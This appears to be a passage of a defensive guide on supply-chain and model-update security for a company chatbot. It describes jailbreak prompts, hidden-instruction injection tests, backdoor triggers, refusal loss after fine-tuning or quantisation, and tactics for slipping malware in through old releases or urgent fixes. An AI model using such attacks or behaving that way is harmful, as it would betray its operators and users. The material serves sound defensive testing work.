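### Adding files to an old release

Until July 2026, an attacker might have avoided the wait by adding a file to an old release. A PyPI release is a collection of files that usually includes the source code and may include ready-built packages for particular operating systems and Python versions. Until then, a project could add files to a release at any time, even years later, and so could anyone who had stolen its publishing token.

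Suppose version 1.4.0 of a package came out two years ago with only source code. An attacker adds a malicious ready-built file to that release. pip normally prefers a suitable ready-built file to source code, so the next fresh install of version 1.4.0 would use the attacker's file. A tool that checked only the release's age would allow the install, because the release is two years old. Pinning the version number wouldn't help, because the number is unchanged.

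A lock file with hashes works because it rejects any file added after the lock file was created. pip's own cooldown also works because it goes by upload time, according to *What's new in pip 26.0* (ichard26, 2026).

PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced that the registry no longer accepts new files for releases more than 14 days old, which prevents attackers from adding malicious files to them. PyPI's staff knew of no attack that had used this method, but thought this was only because attackers had not realised it was possible. They had discussed a limit since January 2024 but hesitated because some projects add files to old releases when a new version of Python comes out. The attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx revived the discussion in March 2026.

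The staff then measured how many projects the change would affect. Of the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Over roughly a year, 1,295 projects across the whole registry had added a file 14 days or more after a release, and 1,611 had done so after seven days or more, according to *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*. These projects now have to publish a new version instead.

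The 14-day limit leaves a gap for anyone with a seven-day cooldown. If their tool counts from the release date, it will accept the release on day 7, but an attacker can still add a file until day 14. PyPI also asks users not to rely on the limit yet, because tools have no official way to confirm that a release is closed, so hashes remain the better protection.

### What a late fix can cost

Most software is exposed to known vulnerabilities for far longer than a week. *Characterizing Dependency Update Practice Of NPM, PyPI and Cargo Packages* (Rahman, Zahan and colleagues, 2024) used releases from 2004 to 2023 to measure how long packages kept using a vulnerable version of a dependency after a fix was available. Among packages with at least one such dependency, the average was 436 days on PyPI, 962 on npm and 366 on Cargo, Rust's package system.

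These averages include abandoned packages, and the researchers did not check whether an attacker could have reached the vulnerable code. Even so, a week adds only 1.6% to 436 days. A team that updates once a year would gain much more security by updating monthly with a cooldown than by worrying about the cooldown.

A week's wait matters more for a team that already updates promptly. Google's security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Another firm, VulnCheck, found that about 32% of the vulnerabilities first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2025 were attacked on or before the day they became public. Updating quickly can't prevent an attack that comes before the fix, but it can shorten the period of exposure.

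Both sets of figures cover only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, which are a small minority of those published. A typical fix is therefore much less urgent than these figures suggest, but it is hard to know in advance which fixes are urgent.

Attackers have targeted AI software, including Langflow, an open-source tool for building chatbots and agents from ready-made blocks. A Langflow function meant to check whether Python code was valid also ran parts of it, and did not require a login. The maintainers released a fix on 31 March 2025. A security firm published details of the vulnerability on 9 April, and by early May the American cybersecurity agency CISA had listed it as one that attackers were using. A team with a seven-day cooldown would have had the fix two days before the details were published.

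In March 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported that attacks on a different Langflow vulnerability began about 20 hours after it was published, so waiting a week to patch would have been too long.

Sometimes no update solves the problem. Attackers took over servers running Ray, a framework that spreads AI work across many machines, because it accepted jobs from anyone who could reach it over the network. Its developers regarded this as a design choice and told users to keep Ray on a private network. Companies that had left it open to the internet needed to change their settings, whether they installed updates at once or waited.

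### Vulnerabilities found by AI models

AI models may shorten the time available for updates. Dawn's *Five Eyes spy alliance warns AI can outpace cybersecurity norms* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give selected technology companies and open-source maintainers early access, so they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. One vulnerability Anthropic reported had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

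In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) says that AI is shortening the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its use in an attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* predicts major changes within months. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that AI lets less skilled attackers take part.

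A warning from agency heads is weaker evidence than a count of attacks, but Mandiant's figures were already moving in the same direction. There is also reason to expect the trend to continue, because a capable model can find a vulnerability within minutes by comparing the code before and after a fix. Projects like Glasswing lead to more fixes, which give attackers more to compare and benefit only the companies that install them.

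### Calculating whether to wait

The company can compare the two risks by estimating its expected loss from a release if it waits d days before installing it:

L(d) = m S(d) C + v F(d) C

- L(d) is the expected loss, meaning the average over many similar releases.
- m is the probability that the release is malicious.
- S(d) is the share of malicious releases that nobody has caught after d days.
- v is the probability that the release fixes a vulnerability that matters to the company.
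- F(d) is the probability that somebody attacks the company through that vulnerability during the d days.
- C is the cost of a successful attack, which for simplicity is the same in both cases.

The first term is the loss from malicious releases, which falls as the company waits. The second is the loss from late fixes, which rises.

Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, so m = 0.0001, and one in 50 contains a fix that matters to the company, so v = 0.02. On the first day nobody has caught a malicious release, so S(0) = 1. After a week eight in ten have been caught, in line with Woodruff's figure, so S(7) = 0.2. F(0) = 0 because the company has not waited. These values are illustrative, and nobody has good measurements of m or v.

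If C is $1 million, installing at once has an expected loss of 0.0001 × 1 × $1 million, or $100. Waiting a week cuts the expected loss from malicious releases to $20 but adds the expected loss from late fixes. If the chance of an attack through the vulnerability in that week is 0.1%, the added loss is 0.02 × 0.001 × $1 million, or $20. The total is then $40, so the company should wait. If the chance is 1%, the total is $220, and it should install at once.

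To find the point where the two choices are equal, set L(7) equal to L(0). C cancels out, and waiting is better if

F(7) < m (S(0) − S(7)) / v = 0.0001 × 0.8 / 0.02 = 0.4%

When the company knows that a release fixes a vulnerability that matters to it, v is 1 and the limit falls to 0.008%, or about one in 12,500. Few teams could be confident that the risk from a serious vulnerability in an internet-facing program is that low.

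Some packages are more likely to be hijacked than others. LiteLLM had three malicious releases in 2026. If it published 300 versions that year, which is a guess, m would be 0.01 and the limits a hundred times higher.

| Release | m | v | Waiting a week is better if the chance of an attack through the vulnerability is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update to an average package | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
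| Known, relevant fix to an average package | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.008% |
| Routine update to a frequently attacked gateway | 0.01 | 0.02 | 40% |
| Known, relevant fix to that gateway | 0.01 | 1 | 0.8% |

The company should therefore almost always wait before installing routine gateway updates. The decision is closer when an update fixes a known vulnerability, and depends on how easily an attacker could exploit that vulnerability.

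A malicious release and an unpatched vulnerability may also do different amounts of harm. A malicious release in the build pipeline can steal every publishing key, while a vulnerability in an isolated PDF reader gives an attacker much less. If the malicious release would do ten times as much harm as the vulnerability, each limit in the table is ten times higher.

The same method applies to choosing between a three-day and a seven-day wait. Suppose that others catch 75% of malicious releases within three days and 80% within seven. For a routine update to an average package, the longer wait is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack through the vulnerability in those extra four days is below 0.025%. Since most discoveries come within hours, the first day or two of a cooldown probably provide most of its benefit.

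Good checks allow the company to install a release sooner, because they reduce the benefit of waiting. If a few hours of checks would catch 90% of malicious releases, whether or not other people had found them, waiting a week would have only a tenth of its former benefit, and the limit for a routine update would fall from 0.4% to 0.04%.

More capable AI models could change all these values. If they find more vulnerabilities and help attackers use them faster, v and F(d) will rise, which favours installing sooner. Better scanners would also favour installing sooner, because they would catch malicious releases within the first few hours. But if AI also helps attackers hijack more packages, m will rise, and waiting will be worth more.

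### Separate tracks for routine updates and urgent fixes

The company needs two rules, because a single rule for all releases will be wrong for many of them. Routine updates should wait three to seven days. An urgent fix should skip the wait but still go through the quick checks: confirming its origin, comparing it with the previous version, scanning it and running it briefly in isolation.

A fix is urgent if the version the company runs has a vulnerability that an attacker could plausibly reach. A flaw in the chatbot's PDF reader needs an urgent fix because suppliers send it files. Fixing the same flaw in a tool that reads only the company's own test files can wait. The company may be able to protect itself while it checks the update, for instance by not accepting new PDFs for a few hours.

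Several tools already make this distinction. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately and, for those updates, overrides the cooldowns built into two JavaScript installers. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay if the installed version has a known vulnerability. Other tools let developers list packages that are exempt from the delay. Tanaka and colleagues found a few projects that used such a list, in some cases to get fixes to security-critical libraries, such as cryptographic packages, quickly.

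Permanently exempting a package from the waiting period is risky, because the exemption would also let through a malicious release if somebody hijacked the package. Cargo's planned cooldown avoids this by requiring a developer who needs a new release early to request that exact version. The next release will still have to wait.

The urgent track is an obvious target for attackers. insanitybit describes how someone who controlled a package could publish a malicious version and then announce a vulnerability in the previous one. Bots would immediately offer the malicious version as a security update, and developers would feel pressure to approve it. On GitHub, a maintainer has to approve a project's security advisory, which makes this harder for an outsider. This requirement doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's account, or a malicious maintainer like Jia Tan.

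Attackers could also use a real vulnerability to get malware installed quickly. A contributor could add a subtle flaw to a project, wait for a release, and then supply a "fix" that contains malware. An attacker with a stolen token could instead wait for a genuine emergency and publish a malicious version with a higher number the next day, when thousands of teams are updating in a hurry.

The company can make such tricks harder by requiring a person to approve each urgent update. That person should check that someone outside the project has confirmed the vulnerability, such as a security firm that has reproduced it. They should also read the changes, since a repair to a PDF reader shouldn't need to add a start-up file or contact a new server. The company should then install the exact version named in the advisory, identified by its hash, and wait the full week before installing any newer version.

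## Testing a new model version before it replaces the old one

An engineer can read the changes in a new version of the PDF reader before she approves it, but she can't review a new version of the chatbot's language model this way. The model may have 8 billion weights, and further training usually changes nearly all of them by tiny amounts. A program can subtract the old weights from the new ones in minutes, but the result is another 8 billion numbers, none of which corresponds to a behaviour such as refusing to reveal salaries.

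More refined measurements of a model's internals may not help either. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared small models with their quantised copies, measuring how far quantisation had moved the direction in a model's internal representations that researchers associate with refusals. The direction had hardly moved in any copy (the similarity was above 0.97, where 1 means identical), yet some copies had stopped refusing many harmful requests.

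The company therefore has to run both versions and compare what they do. A regression test checks whether the new version still does what the old one did correctly.

### What counts as a new version

Any change in how the chatbot turns a question into an answer creates a new version, even if the model keeps its name.

| What changes | How it can alter the answers |
|---|---|
| Weights | Further training may change the answer to any question |
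| Tokenizer | The same sentence reaches the model as different tokens |
| Chat template | The model may no longer recognise where the system prompt ends |
| Quantisation | Rounding moves nearly every weight slightly |
| Inference library | A new default setting or method of calculation can change which token comes next |
| System prompt | A new instruction may conflict with an old one |
| Hosted model | The provider may change any of the above behind the same name |

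A system prompt is only a few lines of text, but changing it can affect a chatbot more than new weights do. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Settings in the inference library can also matter, such as the option in some libraries to save memory by storing the model's intermediate results at lower precision. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines whether this makes models comply with requests they used to refuse, even though the weights stay the same. It checks each prompt separately, because an average could hide the change.

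### Changes that average scores hide

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, distinguishes two kinds of change when a new model replaces an old one: wrong answers that become right (positive flips) and right answers that become wrong (negative flips). The change in the average score shows only the difference between the numbers of each.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found many such flips between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered separately. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers had changed, so the update had corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

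Some of the largest changes were in the format of the answers. The share of GPT-4's programs that worked as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code despite an instruction to write only code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June programs worked, compared with 52% of the March ones. GPT-4 had become better at programming, but the update would have broken any automated system that ran its output directly.

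"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" is best known for finding that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and it called nearly every number composite. Half of the numbers were composite, so it still scored 51%. An engineer who saw only the score might think the model was guessing at random, but reading a few of the answers would have shown that it gave almost the same answer every time.

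More recent studies find the same churn in open models. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each, because a model may answer a question differently each time. Qwen 3's average score was 2.8 points higher. It did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, and the median change on these questions was nine more or nine fewer correct answers out of ten. It did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law. A company with a chatbot for legal questions could have chosen Qwen 3 for its higher average and got worse answers.

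When Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, up to 299 declines were within the range expected by chance, so 254 is not unusual. Judging by the figures, however, the shuffling seems to have randomised only the direction of each question's change. About half of the 560 changes, or 280, would then be declines by chance. If so, the result is little reason to doubt the individual declines.

A small update can also cause many negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of them when the new model's average gain was smaller. Predicting which answers had become wrong would save the company a lot of work. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested ways to do this on six updates of open models. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best guide for multiple-choice questions. Measures that compared the two versions were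 more often useful for harder mathematics and programming, but no measure worked for every task and update.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three cases they highlight, because the old model also gets some of those questions wrong.

### Changes in what a model refuses

An update may also make a model more or less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Chen and colleagues asked 100 questions that a model should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. When they added a popular hostile prompt that tells the model to play an amoral character, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% in March to 31% in June, but GPT-3.5 answered nearly everything in both months. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points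 out that a new model may be vulnerable to an attack that the old one resisted. The company should therefore save every attack its chatbot has resisted and try it again on each new version.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if the training data is harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats reduced safety the most. Fine-tuning on a staff handbook full of bullet points might therefore reduce safety more than its harmless content suggests.

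Quantisation can have a similar effect without any training. Kadadekar tested 45 compressed copies of six models. In nine of them, writing quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, but refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. In the worst case, a small Llama model's score for similarity to a reference text rose by 8.5 points while its refusals fell by 68 points. A company that tested only writing quality would probably have approved all nine.

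Seven of those nine copies used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that store each weight in four bits. Refusals hardly changed in GGUF copies that kept about five bits or more per weight. These results may not apply to larger models, because none of the six had much more than 7 billion parameters. Another limitation is that language models judged the answers. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes earlier findings that compression sometimes makes a model refuse more, and that moderate compression can leave a model as trustworthy as before or even more so. The company can't assume which effect compression will have, so it needs to test the exact copy it will run.

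### Hosted models that change without notice

A company that rents a model may get a new version without choosing to. Names such as gpt-5-chat-latest are aliases, which the provider can point at a different model at any time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested this alias in October 2025 with a simulated user who expressed delusions or conspiracy theories, and compared the results with those of an earlier project that had used the same 14 opening messages in August. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging the delusion, as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed. The change was an improvement, but it meant that test results from August no longer applied.

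A dated model name should offer more stability, but may not guarantee it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, and got opposite results in the two months. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it, but OpenAI has not confirmed this, and a change in the software that runs the model might also explain the difference. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) warns that a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. It reports that a hosted model with a fixed version began refusing two veterinary questions, and that one measure of its bias halved while a related one stayed the same.

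The company can watch for such changes cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the models gave for the next token. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for a lasting shift in the average. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay exactly as published, and none affected the 19 OpenAI models in the study. No provider confirmed a change. Two declined to give details, and two did not reply.

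This monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year for one model at GPT-4.1's prices. It cannot show what has changed, so an alarm should trigger the company's regression tests. Only 23% of the hosted models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway service, returned the probabilities. For the others, the company can ask the same few dozen questions every day and compare the answers.

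### Comparing two versions statistically

Suppose the company puts 1,000 test questions to both models. The old model gets 900 right and the new one 890.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 20 | 80 |

McNemar's test can show whether a difference of ten questions is more than chance. It ignores the 950 questions on which the models were both right or both wrong, and asks whether the other 50 are split unevenly:

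statistic = (30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 100 / 50 = 2.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.16, which means that if each of the 50 questions had been equally likely to favour either model, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about 16% of the time. Statisticians usually want a p-value below 5% before they call a difference real, so the company cannot conclude that the new model is worse overall. It also can't conclude that the two are equally good. A split of 32 to 18 would have given a p-value below 5%.

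Someone at the company still needs to read the 30 negative flips, because the test counts a misspelled name and a leaked salary equally. If the 30 are unrelated slips, the company might accept them. But if 12 of them concern parental leave for part-time staff, the new model probably has a specific fault that will affect every part-time employee who asks about it, and the 20 improvements elsewhere wouldn't help those people.

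The p-value can look more reassuring when more answers have changed. If 90 answers had become wrong and 80 had become right, the new model would have made three times as many new mistakes. The scores would still be 900 and 890, but the statistic would fall to about 0.6 and the p-value would rise to 0.44.

Published rates of negative flips are not always comparable, because researchers calculate them in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides the number of flips by the total number of questions, which would give 3.0% here. Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of questions the old model got right, which would give 3.3%.

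Some flips are random, and the company can estimate how many by running the old model twice and comparing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test. When Chen and colleagues repeated an opinion survey on each of two versions of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% changed, far more than random variation would explain. If the company's old model changes from right to wrong or back on 20 of the 1,000 questions between two runs, perhaps 20 of the 50 flips in the table are random too.

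Repeating each question also makes the comparison more reliable. Cacioli tested an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 by comparing the results from single answers with those from ten repetitions of each question. The single answers missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the model had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 changes they showed were noise. He estimates that three repetitions are enough for good reliability. The company could ask each question three times and count it as right if at least two of the answers are correct.

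### What a test with no failures proves

The company will want to see no serious failures in testing, such as revealing one employee's medical leave to another. If the true rate of such failures is r, the probability of passing n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

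If a model passes all 300 tests, its failure rate is probably below 1%. If employees ask 1,000 such questions a day, there could still be almost ten failures a day. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one of the 300 tests fails, the upper limit on the rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule applies only to inputs like those in the tests. Three hundred rewordings of one request are not 300 independent tests, and a clean result in English shows little about attacks in Polish. The rule also doesn't limit the risk from an attacker, who can deliberately choose a rare input, such as a backdoor's secret trigger.

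### A procedure for the company chatbot

Most of the work comes before the first update, when the company collects perhaps 1,000 real questions from the chatbot's records, removes personal details, and has the staff who know the policies write the correct answers. Some questions should have no answer in the documents, to test whether the model makes up answers. The company should keep the set private, because a model trained on the questions could score well without being any better. It also needs to add questions regularly, since employees will ask about new things.

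A separate set of tests covers security and permissions. In these tests, an employee asks for a colleague's salary, a retrieved document contains a hidden instruction, or a user tries to make the chatbot send an email it shouldn't. The set also needs harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how to report harassment, because otherwise a model that refused everything would pass.

The company should then write down its limits before anyone sees the results, because people who have spent a month preparing for a new model will find reasons to excuse a bad score. The numbers below are illustrative.

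| Test | Limit |
|---|---|
| 300 attempts to get another employee's data | No successes |
| 300 documents with hidden instructions | No more successes than with the old model, and none that send data outside the company |
| 1,000 real questions | At most 15 fewer right answers, and someone has read every negative flip |
| 200 harmless questions on sensitive subjects | At most two more refusals than with the old model |
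| Requests that need a fixed format | Every answer works in the program that receives it |

Both versions now answer the same questions, with the same retrieved passages and the same settings. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes changing the model and the prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of update, because nobody can tell which change caused a difference. The company should test the new model with the old prompt first, then change the prompt and test again.

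The computing is cheap. Asking two models 1,000 questions, three times each, produces 6,000 answers. If each answer is 300 tokens long, the output would cost $90 at Claude Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, plus the cost of the input. Reading the 50 flips at three minutes each would take someone two and a half hours. Another language model can do the first round of marking, but a person should check anything important. In Kadadekar's study, two language models judging the same answers agreed on 89.9% of them.

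If the new model stays within the limits, the company can test it on live questions for a week. It sends each question to both models but shows employees only the old model's answers. At 1,000 questions a day, this gives 7,000 pairs of answers to compare, on subjects that people are asking about now. The company must disable the new model's tools during the test, or the chatbot might send every email twice.

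Next, 5% of employees get the new model. Choosing a fixed group of people is better than choosing 5% of questions, because nobody then gets a different model halfway through a conversation. If complaints or refusals exceed the limits, the company returns to the old version. It can do this only if it has kept the old weights, tokenizer, template, inference library and system prompt together, since the old weights may behave differently with a new library. A company that rents its model should also test a replacement well before the provider retires the old version.

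### Why fixes do not reach derived models

Sometimes a fault in the base model prompts an update. Suppose the publisher discovers that a certain phrase makes the model ignore its system prompt, and releases corrected weights. With a software package, the next unpinned install would fetch the correction, but an existing fine-tuned model does not receive it automatically because it is a separate copy with its own weights.

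If B stands for the original base weights and D for the change the company made by fine-tuning, the company runs B + D. The publisher now offers B + F, where F is the fix, but the company's model still has the fault. The company can fine-tune the corrected base model again if it still has the training data and settings, though the new fine-tuning may undo part of the fix, just as training on school mathematics weakened refusals. It could instead add the fix directly to its current weights to get B + D + F. This takes minutes, but nobody has tested that combination of weights.

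A company that uses someone else's fine-tuned model usually can't do the first of these, because it doesn't have the data. It has to wait for the person who made the model, who may have lost interest years ago. Compressed copies have the same problem, since someone must compress the corrected weights.

Meanwhile, attackers can use the old base model to prepare their attacks. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts developed on a base model work better on models derived from it than prompts developed on unrelated models. The company therefore needs to trace its own model back to its base model, through any models in between. Otherwise, it won't know that a warning about the base model applies to its chatbot.

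Some evidence suggests that people keep using flawed models, although it concerns unsafe files, not behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues traced publicly flagged models into 185 software packages and found that some models fine-tuned from a flagged text classifier had inherited its unsafe file format. A behavioural fix might spread even more slowly than a format fix, which requires no retraining.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that restores some safety to a model after fine-tuning, without further training. According to the paper, an organisation that downloads such a model must choose whether to deploy, block or patch it, usually without knowing exactly how the supplier trained it. A patch could help when nobody can repeat the fine-tuning, but the patched model is another new version and needs testing like any other.

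### Why a correction needs full tests

Correcting one behaviour in a model can cause faults in others. Publishers often try to train models out of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) shows that this can also make a model less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user supplies good evidence. For example, an employee might paste in the new leave policy and find that the chatbot still repeats the old one.

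The paper separately measures how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects without giving a reason, and how often it corrects a wrong answer when given evidence. A company that tested only the first would give a perfect score to a model that never changed its answers.

An urgent fix still shouldn't wait a month for tests. If the test sets already exist, the automated tests take a few hours, and the company can read the negative flips the same day. In the meantime, it can block the dangerous phrase with the chatbot's input filter. The filter won't stop every rewording, so the company may also want to turn off the chatbot's more dangerous tools, such as email, until it has installed the corrected model.

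## Who should do the checking, and what laws and standards ask

A company that follows all this advice will spend a lot of time checking software it did not write. It could avoid some of this work by writing parts of the chatbot in-house, using fewer components or buying closed products, whose makers keep the source code private.

### Writing or buying the parts instead

Writing a component in-house makes sense when the company needs only a small part of what a package does. LiteLLM supports dozens of model providers. A company that uses two of them might manage with a few hundred lines of its own code, and no outsider could publish a new version of it. But PDF is a complicated format, so a PDF reader that two busy developers wrote in a month would probably have more vulnerabilities than a popular one, and nobody outside the company would be looking for them.

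The illustrative figures from the cooldown calculation show roughly how much using fewer packages helps. If one release in 10,000 is malicious and the company takes a new release of each of its hundred packages every month, it takes 1,200 releases a year. Before any waiting or checking, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.9999^1,200, or about 11%. With 60 packages, it would be about 7%. But a frequently attacked gateway, with one malicious release in 100, carries a risk of about 11% from its own twelve updates, so removing it would help more than removing 40 ordinary packages.

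Buying a closed product leaves most of the checking to the vendor. SolarWinds, an American company, makes Orion, which monitors computer networks. In 2020 attackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence got into SolarWinds' build system and inserted malware into Orion as it was being compiled. SolarWinds signed the infected updates and began sending them out in March, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. Nobody found the malware until December, when the security firm FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network. A one-week cooldown before installing updates would not have helped, and customers had no source code to compare with the product.

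On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines and hospitals. No attacker was involved. The company makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it had sent out a faulty data file that made the software crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. Some customers had deliberately stayed a version or two behind to avoid such accidents, but their computers crashed too because the setting for delaying updates didn't cover data files.

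Closed products also contain open components. Black Duck, a company that audits software, found open-source code in 97% of the commercial codebases it examined for its 2025 report. A customer who buys a closed gateway may be running a hundred open packages without being able to see which ones.

### The case for and against open components

Outsiders can inspect an open component, fix it and keep a copy. Andres Freund could trace slow logins to the XZ backdoor because he could examine the code. If the maintainer of the PDF reader is slow to fix a vulnerability, the company can repair its own copy. It can also keep using an open model after the publisher stops supporting it, whereas a rented model becomes unavailable when the provider retires it. Inspection is less useful for weights than for code, but the company can at least scan open weights for backdoors and be sure that they have not changed.

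However, code that anyone can inspect may still go uninspected. The harmful versions of XZ were public for about five weeks before Freund investigated. Open projects also accept help from strangers, and an overworked maintainer may let one of them publish releases. A company normally interviews and pays the people who publish its software, but this does not fully protect it, since North Korean workers have obtained jobs at technology companies under false names.

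Whether a component is open or closed is therefore a poor guide to the safety of its updates. Buyers learn more by asking whether they can choose when to install an update, test it first and go back to the old version. CrowdStrike's customers could not do any of these things with the data file.

### What maintainers have to work with

Many maintainers have little time for security work. Tidelift, a company that arranges payment for maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them in 2024 and found that 60% were unpaid. Paid maintainers were considerably more likely to follow the security practices the survey asked about. Tidelift has a commercial interest in this finding, and well-run projects may attract money more easily, but paid hours probably make some difference.

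AI companies have begun to contribute money. In January 2026 Anthropic promised $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, partly to develop automatic review of new uploads. That is a large sum for a foundation with a yearly budget of around $5 million. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security from a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Divided equally among the 15,000 most popular packages on PyPI, this would be a single payment of about $830 each, so the money will do more good if it pays for shared tools and a few full-time specialists.

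AI has also given maintainers more work. In January 2026, the maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because so many were worthless and apparently written by AI. Accurate reports also take time, because somebody has to write, test and publish each fix.

### Who is best placed to check

No one in the supply chain can make every check.

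| Who | What they are best placed to check | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Whether a release is genuine, and why each change is there | How other people use the package |
| Registry or hub | Every upload, within minutes | Changes that are harmful only in certain systems |
| Vendor that builds on the component | Whether the new version works with the rest of the product | What each customer's system can reach |
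| Operator, such as the company | Its own questions, permissions and network traffic | Flaws deep in code it never reads |

The registry should do most of the scanning, because one scan there protects everyone. Reading the changes is harder to assign. If a fix to the gateway takes half an hour to read and 1,000 companies read it separately, they spend 500 hours on the same few lines. They could instead share the results, as some organisations that use the Rust language do with cargo-vet, a tool that records who has reviewed which version. But everyone might then rely on one hurried reviewer, so a company should still read the updates to its most sensitive components itself.

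A company that operates an AI system cannot delegate the final checks. For example, only the company knows that its chatbot must not reveal salaries, and only it can block the chatbot's server from contacting unknown addresses.

### What the standards and official guidance ask

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223, requires ("shall") both developers and operators to re-evaluate any released model they plan to use. It only recommends ("should") that developers treat major updates as new versions of a model, with a new round of security testing.

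The company is an operator because it runs the chatbot and a developer because it fine-tuned an adapter, so both requirements and recommendations apply to it. If it downloads new weights, they are a released model that it intends to use, so it has to evaluate them whether or not the publisher did. The weaker wording matters more when the company rents a model. If the provider changes the model behind an alias, the company has not decided to use anything new and may not know there is anything to evaluate. Providing fixed versions through an interface is also only a recommendation.

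ETSI also requires developers and operators to assess the risks of external components. An operator that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing and share the document with users. Developers must publish hashes for the model components they release, and operators must tell users before updating a model. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that operators be able to restore a known good state.

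The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, but adoption did not oblige companies to follow it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) summarises what changed in the revised guidance that cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States issued jointly in March. The changes include a new section on testing whether models behave as expected. The full text, published as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, advises organisations to keep a registry of the specific model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to test each new version before approving it.

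This is clearer than the European standard because it covers every new version, large or small. It is only advice, though, and each organisation decides which measures to put first. NCSC-NZ lists compression and fine-tuning among the ways to disrupt malware or malicious changes hidden in a model. Both may help, but either can also activate a backdoor or weaken a model's refusals, so a company that uses them as a defence needs to test the model again afterwards.

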